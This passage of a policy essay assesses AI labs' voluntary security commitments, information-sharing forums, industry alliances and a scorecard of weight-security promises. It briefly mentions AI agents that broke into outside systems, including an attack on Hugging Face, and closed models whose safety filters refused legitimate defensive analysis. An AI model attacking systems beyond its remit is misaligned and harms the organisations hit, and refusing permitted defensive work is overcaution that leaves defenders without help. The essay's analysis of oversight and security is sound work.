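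In 2025 the forum restricted the exchange to its members, so governments, outside researchers and other AI developers received nothing through it. Members also accept limits on how they use reports. They can, for example, use a rival's jailbreaks to test their own model or to create training data that closes the same gap, but they may not use a rival's account of a new capability to plan a competing product. Without that rule, a lab that warned the others about its model's capabilities would be giving away its research. The rule is probably hard to enforce, though, because an engineer who has read a report cannot easily forget it when she returns to her ordinary work.

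The agreement seems to impose no duty to share anything. The forum's public accounts describe what members may share but mention no requirement to do so, and Meserole called the agreement voluntary. If one member reported forty weaknesses in a year and another reported none, both would have kept the agreement, and the second would still have received forty useful warnings.

The agreement is much more specific about what information it covers than the 2023 promise to "work toward" sharing, but it is no more demanding about how much the companies share. Its practical value is that a security engineer who wants to warn a competitor no longer needs lawyers to negotiate terms first, which could save weeks during an attack.

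### Sharing, reporting and responding

The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response*, a brief published in May 2026, distinguishes three activities that people often treat as one. Suppose, for example, that a lab discovers on a Monday that an intruder has been inside its research network.

The lab's first job is incident response. Its security staff shut the intruder out, work out what was taken and repair the damage, while its lawyers deal with the consequences. The lab may also bring in outside investigators.

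Incident reporting means formally notifying a government body. A law or an agreement usually requires it, defines which events count and sets a deadline. Information flows mainly from the company to the authority, which uses it for oversight.

Information sharing means a lab telling others what it has learned so that they can protect themselves. It can happen even when nothing has gone wrong, and it works best if everyone both shares and receives information.

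The March 2025 agreement provides only for sharing information among members. A member could tell the other five how an intruder got in without telling the government that there had been a break-in. It could also describe the method as something it had "observed", without admitting that the intruder had succeeded.

The forum wants governments to keep incident reporting separate from sharing between companies. If warning its peers triggers a legal duty to report, a company will share less. The forum also argues for precise definitions of a reportable incident and for deadlines that leave time for analysis. It would leave near misses and other minor events to voluntary channels.

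The first argument is convincing, since few companies would volunteer evidence that a regulator might use against them. But a reporting law would bind the forum's own members, and they would benefit from narrow definitions and longer deadlines. The case for leaving near misses to voluntary sharing depends on whether companies actually share them.

### What the forum has disclosed about its first year

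The Frontier Model Forum gave its main account of the results in February 2026, in *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*. It reported that members had "successfully shared" information of the kinds the agreement covers, including security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, and that this material had supported their efforts to make their models safer and more secure. The forum had also used the agreement to develop resources on prompts with both legitimate and dangerous uses in biology and cybersecurity, including evaluation datasets and documents on how models should respond.

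The update contains no numbers, such as a count of reports. It also gives no date for any exchange and no example of a weakness that one member fixed because another had warned it. It does not establish that all six members contributed, because the same statement would be true if two of them had supplied everything. The May brief called the first year's results promising and credited the exchange with concrete improvements at member companies, but did not describe any.

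The forum has good reason to keep the reports themselves secret, since a description of an unrepaired flaw would help attackers. It has less reason to withhold summary figures, which would not help attackers very much. It could publish how many reports members exchanged in each category, how many of the six members contributed at least one, and how long a typical report took to reach the others.

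Meserole urged policymakers to value meaningful signals over volume, which is sensible because a lab could inflate a count by forwarding trivial jailbreaks. The time between discovering a flaw and warning the other labs would be more informative and harder to manipulate. The updates are reasonable evidence that members have used the channel, but very weak evidence that it has made anyone's weights harder to steal, and none of the examples clearly concerns weights.

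The Frontier Model Forum has also carried out only part of its information-sharing mandate, which extends to industry, civil society and government, according to its page *FMF Information Sharing*. In February 2026 it was planning a pilot with other frontier AI companies, and in May it was still exploring how to share with governments. Meserole told Congress that many labs already had separate voluntary channels to the US government, so officials may still have been getting information from the labs, though not through the forum.

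### Where rivals' interests coincide

The best-known use of the forum concerns adversarial distillation. In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher" model. Labs often do this with their own models. It becomes adversarial when an outsider violates another company's terms of service by sending its model huge numbers of questions in order to reproduce the model's abilities. Even perfect weight security would not prevent this, because the outsider doesn't need access to the weights.

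Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (April 2026) reported that the three companies had begun sharing information through the forum to detect attempts by Chinese competitors to copy their models. The report relied on people familiar with the matter. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai said that OpenAI and Anthropic had sought this cooperation despite well-known tensions between their chief executives.

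The labs have a safety argument for the work. Meserole explained that a student model acquires the teacher's capabilities without its safeguards, and that once somebody releases the student openly, criminals can use it without being blocked. But the labs would have a commercial reason to stop the copying even if the copies were harmless, because cheap imitations take customers from them.

Cooperation is easy here for several reasons. A copier that one lab blocks will probably try another, so the lab receiving a warning can use it immediately. The lab giving the warning benefits too, because if Google misses the signs and a competitor copies its model, OpenAI also has to compete with the result. The warning is about an outsider's behaviour, such as a group of accounts sending millions of similar questions, so it reveals little that would embarrass the lab giving it.

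If a lab finds that one of its engineers has sold a set of weights, other labs would benefit greatly from knowing how he did it. But to tell them, the lab would have to admit a serious failure to its competitors, and word might reach its customers and investors. The agreement allows a lab to share information in both cases, but it has little selfish reason to do so in the second.

The distillation case suggests that cooperation works when the adversary is outside the group and harms every member, and when members lose little by sharing the information. But this is a single case, and nobody has published results showing that the sharing stopped any copying. Members may also be sharing more about their own failures than outsiders can see, because people are happier to tell a journalist about joint action against a Chinese competitor than about a break-in.

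The companies had legal doubts even though their interests were so closely aligned. Two months after the Bloomberg report, Meserole asked for clearer guidance on what companies may share under competition and export control law, and said it would be especially valuable for adversarial distillation.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since gone further, by OpenAI's account. In September 2026 its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, told a briefing in Washington that the three had been working together on safety for several weeks (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*, citing Bloomberg). He considered collective safety more important than first obtaining an exemption from competition law, and compared the labs to airlines and aircraft makers, which have cooperated on safety for decades while competing for business.

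If the talks had been going on for "several weeks," they began in about August, after the attack on Hugging Face. If the labs were discussing how to contain their own agents, the talks would be an important exception to the pattern, because the labs would be comparing their own failures. But in his reported remarks, Lehane did not say what the talks covered or mention any resulting commitment. The remarks are evidence of contact between the labs, but there is no promise yet to assess with the four questions.

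### The Coalition for Secure AI

Other industry bodies have many more members and define security more broadly. Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic helped found the Coalition for Secure AI in July 2024. The coalition operates under OASIS Open, a non-profit that develops technical standards, and its scope includes model theft.

The coalition's working groups write guidance and develop tools that any organisation can adopt. One of the first groups dealt with the supply chain for AI software, where a typical problem is checking where a model came from and whether anyone has tampered with it. A customer can check both with a digital signature on the model file, but the signature doesn't stop a thief from copying the file.

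The coalition's work is useful, mostly to the many businesses that buy or adapt AI systems. It is less helpful for judging the labs, because a company can join the coalition and help write its guidance without committing to follow it.

### The Open Secure AI Alliance

Nvidia and dozens of other companies launched the Open Secure AI Alliance on 27 July 2026 (Avcioglu, 2026, *Nvidia, tech leaders launch open alliance to strengthen AI security*). They prominently cited the recent attack on Hugging Face in their case for the alliance. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the break-in with closed AI models, the models' safety filters blocked the work because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. The company instead used GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, to examine more than 17,000 actions by the intruding agents. Nvidia's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance for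 AI Safety* concluded from this that defenders need powerful open models they can run on their own machines.

Members contribute software, including some for containing agents, such as Nvidia's OpenShell, which restricts what an agent can see and do. According to finanzen.at's *NVIDIA baut Allianz für sichere KI auf* (2026), a German-language news report, members also plan common standards for secure test environments and for logs that let investigators reconstruct an agent's actions, but they take on no legally binding obligations by joining. A lab could therefore contribute a tool for confining agents without using it on its own agents.

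Many of the alliance's members want developers to publish model weights, so protecting them is hardly its concern. Its founders asked policymakers not to impose blanket restrictions on open models. This position suits Nvidia, which sells chips to whoever runs a model. It also helps explain why OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which sell access to closed models, were absent at the start.

The alliance made its most relevant proposal a week later, on 4 August, when it had more than 120 members. A working group drafted guidelines for a Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), and the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects, invited comments on them. According to Nvidia's *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency*, organisations would confidentially report incidents and near misses involving AI. SAFE would inform anyone affected, look for controls that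 keep failing, and publish recommendations based on the evidence.

Under the draft, the exchange would publish lessons that everybody could use, and no single vendor could control its findings. Both features would go beyond what the Frontier Model Forum has described. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* reported that the exchange would emphasize learning, without blame or enforcement. It also quoted the Linux Foundation as saying that no widely adopted framework existed for sharing AI failures in confidence. The forum's agreement, then sixteen months old, had six members and was hardly widely adopted, but the remark suggests that the forum's work had made little impression outside them.

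Such an exchange may help most with near misses. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs told the magazine that an agent which tests a boundary and fails never makes the news, although other organisations running similar agents could learn from it. He also pointed out that ordinary methods of disclosing software flaws do not fit these cases, because there may be no faulty program to repair when an agent finds and uses access it should never have had.

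SAFE was still a draft in August. The value of such an exchange depends on the incidents its members report, and companies have the least reason to share information about their own failures. A rule against blame makes reporting less risky, but labs could still choose not to report.

### The cyber defence letter of August 2026

On 27 August 2026, OpenAI published an open letter calling for a worldwide "surge" in cyber defence. Nearly 130 organisations had signed at launch, including Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, according to SecurityWeek's *Tech, Cybersecurity Giants Unite Behind OpenAI-Led Cyber Defense Pledge*. By early September, more than 150 organisations besides OpenAI had signed, according to TechInformed's *OpenAI and 150 tech firms sign letter urging wider defensive AI access*.

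OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense* is more a list of recommendations than a pledge. Its signatories warn that attacks using AI will soon become much more common, and they recommend actions for four groups. Among other things, they say every organisation should make cyber defence an urgent priority and repair its worst weaknesses. Security companies should test defences continuously and share what they learn. Governments should coordinate, pay for the protection of essential services and "impose costs on attackers".

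The fourth group, the frontier AI companies, should give defenders access to models, "significant funding", training and practical help. They should also make it possible to trace an agent's actions to whoever is responsible for the agent, share their monitoring methods, and invest in authorised testing and verified fixes.

Kumari, in *Another AI open letter arrives, but this one is different*, praised the letter for giving each group a detailed plan, which she found largely missing from earlier appeals. The letter lists many activities, but a plan usually also settles who pays, how much and by when. The signatories set no deadlines and, as The Korea Times noted in *Top tech companies urge global response against AI cyber threats* (2026), named no sums. A lab could therefore claim to have started after a very small contribution, such as a free subscription for one rural hospital.

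The advice to raise security standards applies to every organisation, including the labs. Because it is only advice, a lab that signed and then left its own defences unchanged would be hypocritical but would not have broken a promise. The signatories do not mention model weights, and their closest point to containment is the one about tracing agents. They also do not mention that models from OpenAI and Anthropic had recently broken into other organisations' systems during tests, although this would have been strong evidence for the warning.

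The labs also had a commercial interest in the letter. The signatories recommend that organisations use cheaper AI models for routine checks and the most capable ones for the hardest problems, and several of them sell both. The advice may well be sound, since attackers will have such tools too. But so many companies could sign so quickly because the signatories ask the labs mainly to provide more of their products on good terms, while asking hospitals, water companies and governments to change what they do.

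### The encryption statement of December 2026

The joint statement of 2 December 2026 is the shortest of these texts, at two sentences, and contains the most precise request. Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle urged organisations to adopt the US government's standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is encryption designed to resist both today's computers and future quantum computers. ETV Bharat's *US Tech Giants Back Government Push For Quantum-Safe Security* (2026) reproduced the statement.

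In a warning issued the same day, the NSA had announced that leading AI companies had told it about discoveries affecting the security of some encryption now in use, according to Arab News' *Tech companies call for encryption systems upgrade as cybersecurity fears mount*. In a second statement, the NSA and two other government offices said that recent advances in AI did not yet pose an immediate and widespread threat. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, confirmed that the company had been briefed but told the public, "we can't give you all the details yet", according to Reuters' *US tech companies tell organizations to migrate to advanced encryption*.

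Anthropic had just published related research. Its unreleased models had found a method that would, in theory, let a quantum computer solve some of the mathematical problems behind two of the new standards faster than before. The method helps only with keys far larger than anyone uses, and Anthropic still rated both standards among the strongest available. But it said the results lowered its long-term confidence in the type of mathematics behind the standards.

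The episode shows that labs will pass sensitive findings to the government when the weakness is in encryption that everyone uses. Unlike reporting a hole in its own network, such a disclosure makes a lab look good.

The statement commits the companies to very little. They "strongly support" the guidance and are "working to support" others in carrying it out. They do not promise to move their own systems to the new standards or give a date for doing so, though some may already have done so. An outsider could test part of such a promise by connecting to a company's public servers and seeing which encryption they offer, but could not see how the company protects its weights internally.

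Better encryption would do only a little for weight security. The NSA worries that adversaries are collecting encrypted data now to read years later. That is a serious danger for diplomatic cables, which can stay sensitive for decades, but a frontier model loses much of its value within a year or two. A thief would therefore generally prefer to steal the weights from a computer running the model, where the lab has had to decrypt them.

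## Which labs joined and which stayed out

The table below shows which of thirteen developers signed or joined the main texts and alliances described so far, and the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. The EU published this voluntary code in July 2025 to help developers comply with its AI Act. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security.

The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists the sixteen original Seoul signatories, and MLex (2025) reported four more the following February. The European Commission maintains the list for the EU code. News reports on the August 2026 cyber letter, such as SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI, Anthropic and 100-plus firms warn AI attacks are about to explode* (2026), name only some of the signatories, and the entries for the Coalition for Secure AI cover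 only its founders. "Unconfirmed" therefore means a company may or may not have joined. "No" means the company was not a member or signatory as of the date at the top of the column.

| Developer | White House commitments (to Jul 2024) | Seoul (to Feb 2025) | Frontier Model Forum (to Jun 2026) | Coalition for Secure AI | EU code (to Sep 2026) | Cyber letter | Accord (to Dec 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
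| OpenAI | Jul 2023 | May 2024 | Jul 2023 | Jul 2024 | Aug 2025, all chapters | Aug 2026 | Sep 2026 |
| Anthropic | Jul 2023 | May 2024 | Jul 2023 | Jul 2024 | Aug 2025, all chapters | Aug 2026 | Sep 2026 |
| Google | Jul 2023 | May 2024 | Jul 2023 | Jul 2024 | Aug 2025, all chapters | Aug 2026 | Sep 2026 |
| Microsoft | Jul 2023 | May 2024 | Jul 2023 | Jul 2024 | By Sep 2026, all chapters | Aug 2026 | No |
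| Amazon | Jul 2023 | May 2024 | By Jun 2026 | Jul 2024 | By Sep 2026, all chapters | Aug 2026 (its cloud arm) | No |
| Meta | Jul 2023 | May 2024 | By Jun 2026 | Unconfirmed | Refused, Jul 2025 | Unconfirmed | Sep 2026 |
| Nvidia | Sep 2023 | Feb 2025 | No | Jul 2024 | No | Unconfirmed | Sep 2026 |
| xAI | No | May 2024 | No | Unconfirmed | Aug 2025, safety and security only | Unconfirmed | Sep 2026 |
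| Mistral | No | May 2024 | No | Unconfirmed | By Sep 2026, all chapters | Unconfirmed | No |
| Apple | Jul 2024 | No | No | Unconfirmed | No | Unconfirmed | No |
| Zhipu | No | May 2024 | No | Unconfirmed | No | Unconfirmed | No |
| MiniMax | No | Feb 2025 | No | Unconfirmed | No | Unconfirmed | No |
| DeepSeek | No | No | No | Unconfirmed | No | Unconfirmed | No |

### The same few companies

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google joined all seven, and Microsoft and Amazon joined all except the Accord. Joining did not always mean accepting somebody else's terms, because these five set up several of the groups themselves. Four of them founded the Frontier Model Forum, all five helped found the Coalition for Secure AI, and OpenAI published the cyber letter.

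In nearly three years, the forum had added only Amazon and Meta to its four founders. xAI, Nvidia and Mistral all develop advanced models and have signed other safety texts, so they would seem to qualify for membership. None appears to have said publicly why it hasn't joined. If a criminal group tries a new trick on OpenAI's staff, OpenAI can warn Meta through the forum's information-sharing agreement, but it needs another channel to warn xAI.

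xAI stayed out of the 2023 commitments as well as the forum, but it signed in Seoul and joined the Accord. Its safety adviser, Dan Hendrycks, said in Seoul that the promises would help lay the foundation for "concrete domestic regulation". He seems to have valued them partly as a step towards law.

Microsoft and Amazon's absence from the Accord is harder to explain. CNA did not name them among those at the December meeting of signatories either. It gave no reason for their absence, and neither company appears to have explained it publicly. A general dislike of voluntary promises is unlikely to be the reason, since both have signed nearly everything else. Their absence matters because both run large cloud businesses whose data centres other labs use. If a lab's agent starts attacking outside systems from rented machines, the owner of those machines may be well placed to notice and cut the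 connection, but the Accord does not commit Microsoft or Amazon to doing so.

### Chinese companies and their own pledge

Some gaps in the table reflect who was invited. The White House described the first fifteen signatories of the 2023 commitments as leading US companies, and the sixteenth was Apple. The Accord's six signatories are American too. A "no" for Mistral or Zhipu in those columns therefore shows very little about its willingness to sign.

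Zhipu was the only Chinese company to sign the Seoul commitments in May 2024. MiniMax and 01.AI joined in February 2025, just before the Paris summit. DeepSeek did not, though its app had recently become famous enough to cause a sharp fall in Nvidia's share price. The company does not appear to have given a public reason.

DeepSeek has no confirmed entry in the table, but it has made joint promises in China. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes a pledge that seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu and ByteDance, signed in December 2024 under a state-backed industry alliance. The companies promised to assess models for safety before release, keep testing them afterwards, and set up a process for managing and promptly fixing security vulnerabilities. Five more companies signed an updated version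 in July 2025. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for the ability to copy themselves and to carry out cyberattacks, but it has not published the results.

Like the Western pledges, the Chinese one commits companies to processes without specifying what kind of attacker their defences must stop. But Chinese and Western companies have mostly made their promises to different audiences. An American lab that worries about falling behind DeepSeek gets little reassurance from a pledge that DeepSeek made to a Chinese industry body.

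### Reasons for refusing, and for signing

Meta gave the clearest refusal to sign the EU's AI code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainties for model developers and included measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Says It Won’t Sign EU’s AI Code, Calling It Overreach* (2025). He also argued that it could slow AI progress in Europe and harm European companies.

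Meta had already signed the 2023 and Seoul commitments, and it later signed the Accord. Unlike those texts, the EU code is tied to a binding law. Meta may therefore be willing to make voluntary promises but reluctant to accept ones that a regulator could use against it. That would fit Kaplan's complaint about legal uncertainty, though he might have objected to the same measures in a purely voluntary text.

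OpenAI saw the same link to the law as a reason to sign. The Decoder's *Meta refuses to sign EU's AI Code of Practice, citing legal uncertainty* reported that OpenAI considered the code a workable way to meet EU rules and expand in the region. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that signatories could also expect less scrutiny from regulators and smaller fines. The US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. A company might have signed because it was the easiest way to comply with a law it could not avoid, whatever it thought of the code's security measures.

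xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. It said at the time that other parts of the code would harm innovation and that the copyright chapter was overreach. This partial signature makes no difference to weight security or containment, because xAI accepted the same security chapter as OpenAI and Anthropic.

Apple, Nvidia, DeepSeek, Zhipu and MiniMax are also missing from the EU list, apparently without public explanation. Their absence may not mean they object to the code. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, developers can sign at any time, and those who don't sign must show in other ways that they comply with the law.

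Of the American companies in the table, Apple has signed the fewest of these texts, but it takes part in other joint security work. It signed the December 2026 encryption statement, and Kumari lists Apple and Nvidia among the participants in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for using advanced AI to secure critical software. Neither commits Apple to protecting model weights.

### Developers that publish their weights

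A promise to prevent theft makes little sense for weights that anyone can download. Meta, Mistral, Nvidia, DeepSeek, Zhipu and MiniMax have published the weights of some of their models, and Nvidia reported in July 2026 that xAI planned to do so for its Grok models. When Meta signed in Seoul, its president of global affairs, Nick Clegg, used his statement to promote Llama 3, which Meta had just released openly. That release was consistent with the Seoul text, which mentions only "unreleased" weights.

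The promise can still apply before release. Suppose a developer finishes training a model on 1 March and publishes the weights on 1 May. A thief who copies the weights on 15 March gets them 47 days early, which could matter if the model is good at finding software flaws that defenders have not yet repaired. After 1 May the thief has no advantage, because anyone can get the weights for free.

Open-weight developers also need to protect their models from tampering. An employee who secretly alters the weights before release could plant a hidden flaw in every downloaded copy. If a developer decides to keep its most dangerous model closed, it also has to guard those weights as carefully as any other lab. This may be why METR found weight security in the safety policies of both Meta and Nvidia.

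Open releases also limit what the closed labs can achieve by protecting their own weights. If the best closed model is six months ahead of the best open one, a thief who steals it gains about six months, and the gain shrinks to very little as that gap closes. A pact among closed labs would therefore protect only their lead over the open developers, and it would not stop those developers from catching up.

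Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that open-weight models become harder to control as they grow more capable, because nobody can revoke or update weights after release. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) described the July attack on Hugging Face as a live test of this argument, but it was a weak one because the attacking models were OpenAI's own and OpenAI still controlled their weights. Nvidia responds that keeping weights closed does not stop determined attackers from seeking powerful AI.

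Axios suggested that a company's business model helps predict its position, but there are exceptions. Google and OpenAI signed an industry letter supporting open-weight AI in July 2026, and Anthropic did not. Meta signed the letter but was not among the first partners in Nvidia's Open Secure AI Alliance, while Amazon and Microsoft were.

These differences make a common rule on weight security harder to write. A requirement to meet SL3 would make an open-weight developer spend heavily to guard a file it may plan to release within weeks. If the rule exempted such developers, the closed labs would bear the cost while competitors published similar models. Containment raises fewer of these difficulties, because an agent Meta is testing can break into a hospital's network whether or not Meta plans to publish the weights. The Accord's silence on weight theft may have made it easier for Meta, Nvidia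 and xAI to sign.

### Joining is weak evidence of good security

Companies that already do what a commitment requires have the least to lose by signing it. In Seoul, OpenAI's representative pointed to the safety framework the company had adopted the year before, and Microsoft's president traced its work on responsible AI to 2016. METR dates the first published policy of this kind to September 2023, eight months before the summit. For a company with such a policy, the promise to publish one required almost no new work. Similarly, most of the vendors that signed the cyber letter already sold AI security products, according to SiliconANGLE.

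This creates a problem of self-selection. If five of ten labs had reached SL3 and the other five SL2, the first five might sign a pledge to maintain SL3 because they already met it. A researcher comparing the two groups a year later would find that every signatory had better security than every non-signatory, even though the pledge had changed nothing. Outside scorecards give Frontier Model Forum members higher marks, but this too may reflect which labs joined rather than any effect of membership.

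Amazon, Meta and xAI published their first safety frameworks only after signing the Seoul commitments, so the promise may well have influenced them. Nvidia and MiniMax can be compared more closely because they joined the commitments at the same time. In March 2025, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed both as not yet having published a framework. By December, twelve companies had published policies, including Nvidia but not MiniMax. Nvidia may have acted because of the promise, but it could also have been responding to customers or new laws.

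Outsiders cannot tell from a company's published policy how well it guards its weights. Meta's refusal to sign the EU code is also not evidence that its security is poor, since a company can dislike a regulator's terms and still have excellent security.

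## What outside scorecards found

Signing a commitment is weak evidence of good security, so several outsiders, starting with journalists, have tried to assess what the companies did afterwards. In July 2024, a year after the White House commitments, MIT Technology Review asked the seven original signatories how they had met each one, and all except Inflection replied. The magazine found signs of investment in safety research and of technical work such as red-teaming and watermarking (marking AI-generated content so that people can recognise it). It found less evidence of sharing information and letting outsiders report flaws. Wang and colleagues, who summarise this audit, largely agree with it and with a 2023 assessment by the journalist Kevin Roose, but note that the journalists had only the companies' brief answers to work from.

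### Sixteen companies and thirty indicators

Wang and colleagues assessed all sixteen signatories. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken from the commitments' wording, and judged every company on every indicator, making 480 judgements in all. A company earned a point if it had published enough to show that it had done what the indicator described, and zero if it had published too little or nothing the researchers could find.

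The researchers scored companies only on what they had released about themselves by 31 December 2024, excluding leaks, press reports and outside analysis. They considered this fairer because each company could control its own score by deciding what to publish. They started with each company's main documents, such as technical reports and safety policies, then used an AI search tool to find more. They reviewed hundreds of documents. For indicators about a particular model, they assessed the company's flagship, such as OpenAI's o1 or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

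Two of the authors independently scored all 480 cases on whether a company had kept its word, and agreed on 363, or 75.6%. All four authors settled the rest by discussion. They call the initial match rate substantial agreement, which seems generous. If each scorer awarded points about as often as they were awarded in the final results, the two would have agreed about half the time by chance, so 75.6% is roughly midway between chance and perfect agreement. The authors blame much of the disagreement on ambiguous wording in the commitments, which supports the complaint that the promises are vague.

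### The overall scores

The companies scored 53.3% on average. OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 points (83.3%). Apple came last with four (13.3%), though it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

These totals include points for promises that did not apply. Eight of the companies had no flagship model that produced images or sound, so the researchers gave them full marks by default for watermarking. Anthropic got four of its 24 points this way. This is partly why watermarking has the highest average of the eight commitments, 92.2%. The overall score also covers matters such as privacy research and AI education, so it is a poor guide to a company's security.

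The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places, averaging 74.4% against 40.7% for the other ten companies. Part of this gap is circular, because the researchers gave every member two points for information sharing simply for belonging to the forum. Removing those two indicators for everyone still leaves a gap of about 30 percentage points, down from about 34. The forum probably didn't produce the rest of the gap. Amazon and Meta joined only in May 2024, seven months before the cut-off, and much of what earned them points predated their joining. The forum's members are large companies at the centre of AI development, and they probably had more to publish to begin with.

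Wang and colleagues also found that the July 2023 signatories averaged 69.0%, against 44.6% for the September group. This nearly repeats the previous finding, since six of the seven July signatories are the forum's six members. The seventh, Inflection, scored 36.7%, below the September average.

### Weight security: 17% or 22.9%

The researchers split the commitment on model weights into three indicators. The table's last column leaves out Palantir, a data-analysis company whose marks need separate treatment.

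| Indicator | What earned a point | Companies that earned it |
|---|---|---|
| Secure storage | Controls that protect the weights in particular; general cloud security did not count | Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI |
| Insider threats | A programme for detecting them that covers the company's models or AI services | Anthropic |
| Restricted access | Access to weights only for staff whose role requires it | Google, Microsoft, OpenAI |

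OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft scored two points out of three, and Amazon and Google scored one. According to the paper, the other eleven companies scored zero.

The paper's abstract gives the average for this commitment as 17%, but its main text gives 22.9%. The abstract's figure matches the companies' scores. Sixteen companies could each earn three points, one per indicator, for a maximum of 48. Three companies earned two points each, two earned one point each, and the other eleven earned none, for a total of 8 points, or 16.7%.

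According to the appendix, the higher figure counts all three points for Palantir, which the researchers awarded by default because, to their knowledge, it does not develop frontier models. Those three points bring the total to 11 out of 48, or 22.9%. But the same paper lists Palantir among the eleven companies with zero. The researchers seem to have changed their minds about Palantir's score and updated only some of the figures.

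The overall average of 53.3% has the same problem, because it includes Palantir's three points and a point for Scale AI that appears in the summary of scores but is denied in the appendix. Without these four points, the average is 52.5%. Wang and colleagues' abstract for the October 2025 conference version gives 52%, which probably reflects the corrected scores. The differences are small and don't affect any conclusion about the frontier labs.

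Palantir is hard to score because it has little occasion to keep a promise to protect model weights. It looks like the industry's best protector of weights if given three points and negligent if given zero. Leaving it out gives the remaining companies 8 points out of 45, or 17.8%. Wang and colleagues recommend writing future commitments for particular kinds of company, partly because a promise to guard weights makes little sense for a company that hardly develops models.

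For the same reason, the 17% average is a misleading summary of the frontier labs. Members of the Frontier Model Forum earned all eight points, out of a possible 18 for the group, which gives them an average of 44%. Many of the companies that lower the overall average, such as Adobe and Salesforce, are not where a foreign intelligence service would look for the most capable models.

Meta is the only forum member that scored zero. According to the appendix, Meta had said it intended to detect insider threats but had given no evidence of doing so. The researchers judged Meta on Llama 3.3, whose weights it had already published, although the White House text covers only unreleased weights.

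### How little a point can rest on

The points depend on fairly thin evidence. OpenAI earned its point for restricted access by describing AccessManager, an internal service that controls who can reach sensitive resources, including model weights. Anthropic earned its point for insider threats because its safety policy indicated that it had an insider-threat programme. Neither disclosure shows how well the measure works. A lab whose access system could stop only amateurs would get the same one point as a lab whose system could stop a foreign intelligence service.

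Small differences in wording could also decide whether a company got a point. Anthropic did not get the point for restricted access because its policy discussed tools for managing access without specifying that they limited access to model weights. Cohere, a Canadian AI company, missed the same point because it had written about access to cloud infrastructure and other sensitive tools. Yet the appendix credits Google for access controls that admit only necessary personnel, and Microsoft for access controls on its "AI technology". As described in the appendix, neither statement is clearly more specific to weights than Cohere's, though the full documents may have been clearer.

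This hardly changes the average, which would fall to 12.5% if Google and Microsoft lost the point and rise to 18.8% if Cohere gained it. The finding that companies published very little about how they protect weights is therefore more reliable than any single company's score.

Some of the scores are also out of date. Meta and Nvidia scored zero here, but by December 2025 METR had found that both companies' safety policies covered weight security. Whether they would now earn a point depends on whether a scorer read those policies as describing existing controls or stating intent.

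### Outside reports of flaws

The commitment to reward outsiders who report flaws had the second-lowest average score, at 34.4%. Only weight security scored lower. Eight companies scored zero on rewarding outsiders, which surprised Wang and colleagues because a company that wants people to claim a bounty has good reason to advertise it.

The low average partly reflects how the researchers divided the commitment, which let companies either start a new scheme or extend an existing one. They made each option a separate indicator, so a company that did only one of them kept its promise but scored 50%. Google, for example, extended its existing programme to cover attacks on generative AI and lost a point for not establishing a new one. Inflection lost a point for not adding AI to an existing programme, although it had none.

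If either option counts as keeping the promise, eight of the sixteen companies (50%) kept it: Adobe, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. These eight include every member of the Frontier Model Forum. The record is much better than the published average suggests, at least for the labs with the most valuable models.

The remaining eight companies still showed little progress. Apple had extended its bounty to the computing system that runs its AI, but not to the AI models. Companies tend to assess themselves more leniently than outsiders do. Salesforce, for example, cited its bounty programme as evidence that it had met the commitment, but the programme did not specify that the company's AI systems were eligible, and the researchers disagreed with Salesforce's assessment.

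### Information sharing

Companies averaged 53% on information sharing, but the four indicators behind that figure gave very different results.

| Indicator | Companies with a point |
|---|---|
| Belongs to a forum for developing standards and best practices | 16 of 16 |
| Shares non-public safety information with other companies | 9 of 16 |
| Belongs to a forum that shares sensitive information on risks | 7 of 16 |
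| Shares non-public safety information with government | 2 of 16 |

Every company earned the first point by belonging to a consortium run by the US government's AI safety institute. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing with government, because their agreements gave the institute access to their models. Testifying to Congress and selling AI systems to government departments did not count.

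The criteria for the point on sharing with other companies required information beyond what was already public, but the researchers gave the point to the forum's six members because they were members, and to IBM and Salesforce because they belonged to another industry group, the AI Alliance. Scale AI, the ninth company, has the point in the summary of scores but not in the appendix, where the researchers withheld it because Scale AI's partnerships with other companies were commercial. The forum's members did not sign their information-sharing agreement until three months after the cut-off, though the forum had run trial briefings before then. The indicator therefore mostly records which groups a company had joined, and does not establish that any company had warned another about a threat.

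Meta claimed to have met the sharing commitment by publishing information about its models' capabilities and limitations. The researchers gave this no credit as sharing, but counted it under public reporting, where it earned Meta some points.

### Security that companies keep quiet about

A company might protect its weights very well but publish nothing about its defences, because a description could help a thief. It would then score zero on weight security. Wang and colleagues accept that openness carries this risk, and they acknowledge that the companies never promised to publish most of the information. Only one of the eight commitments, the one on public reporting, requires disclosure, so a zero on weight security does not show that a company broke a promise.

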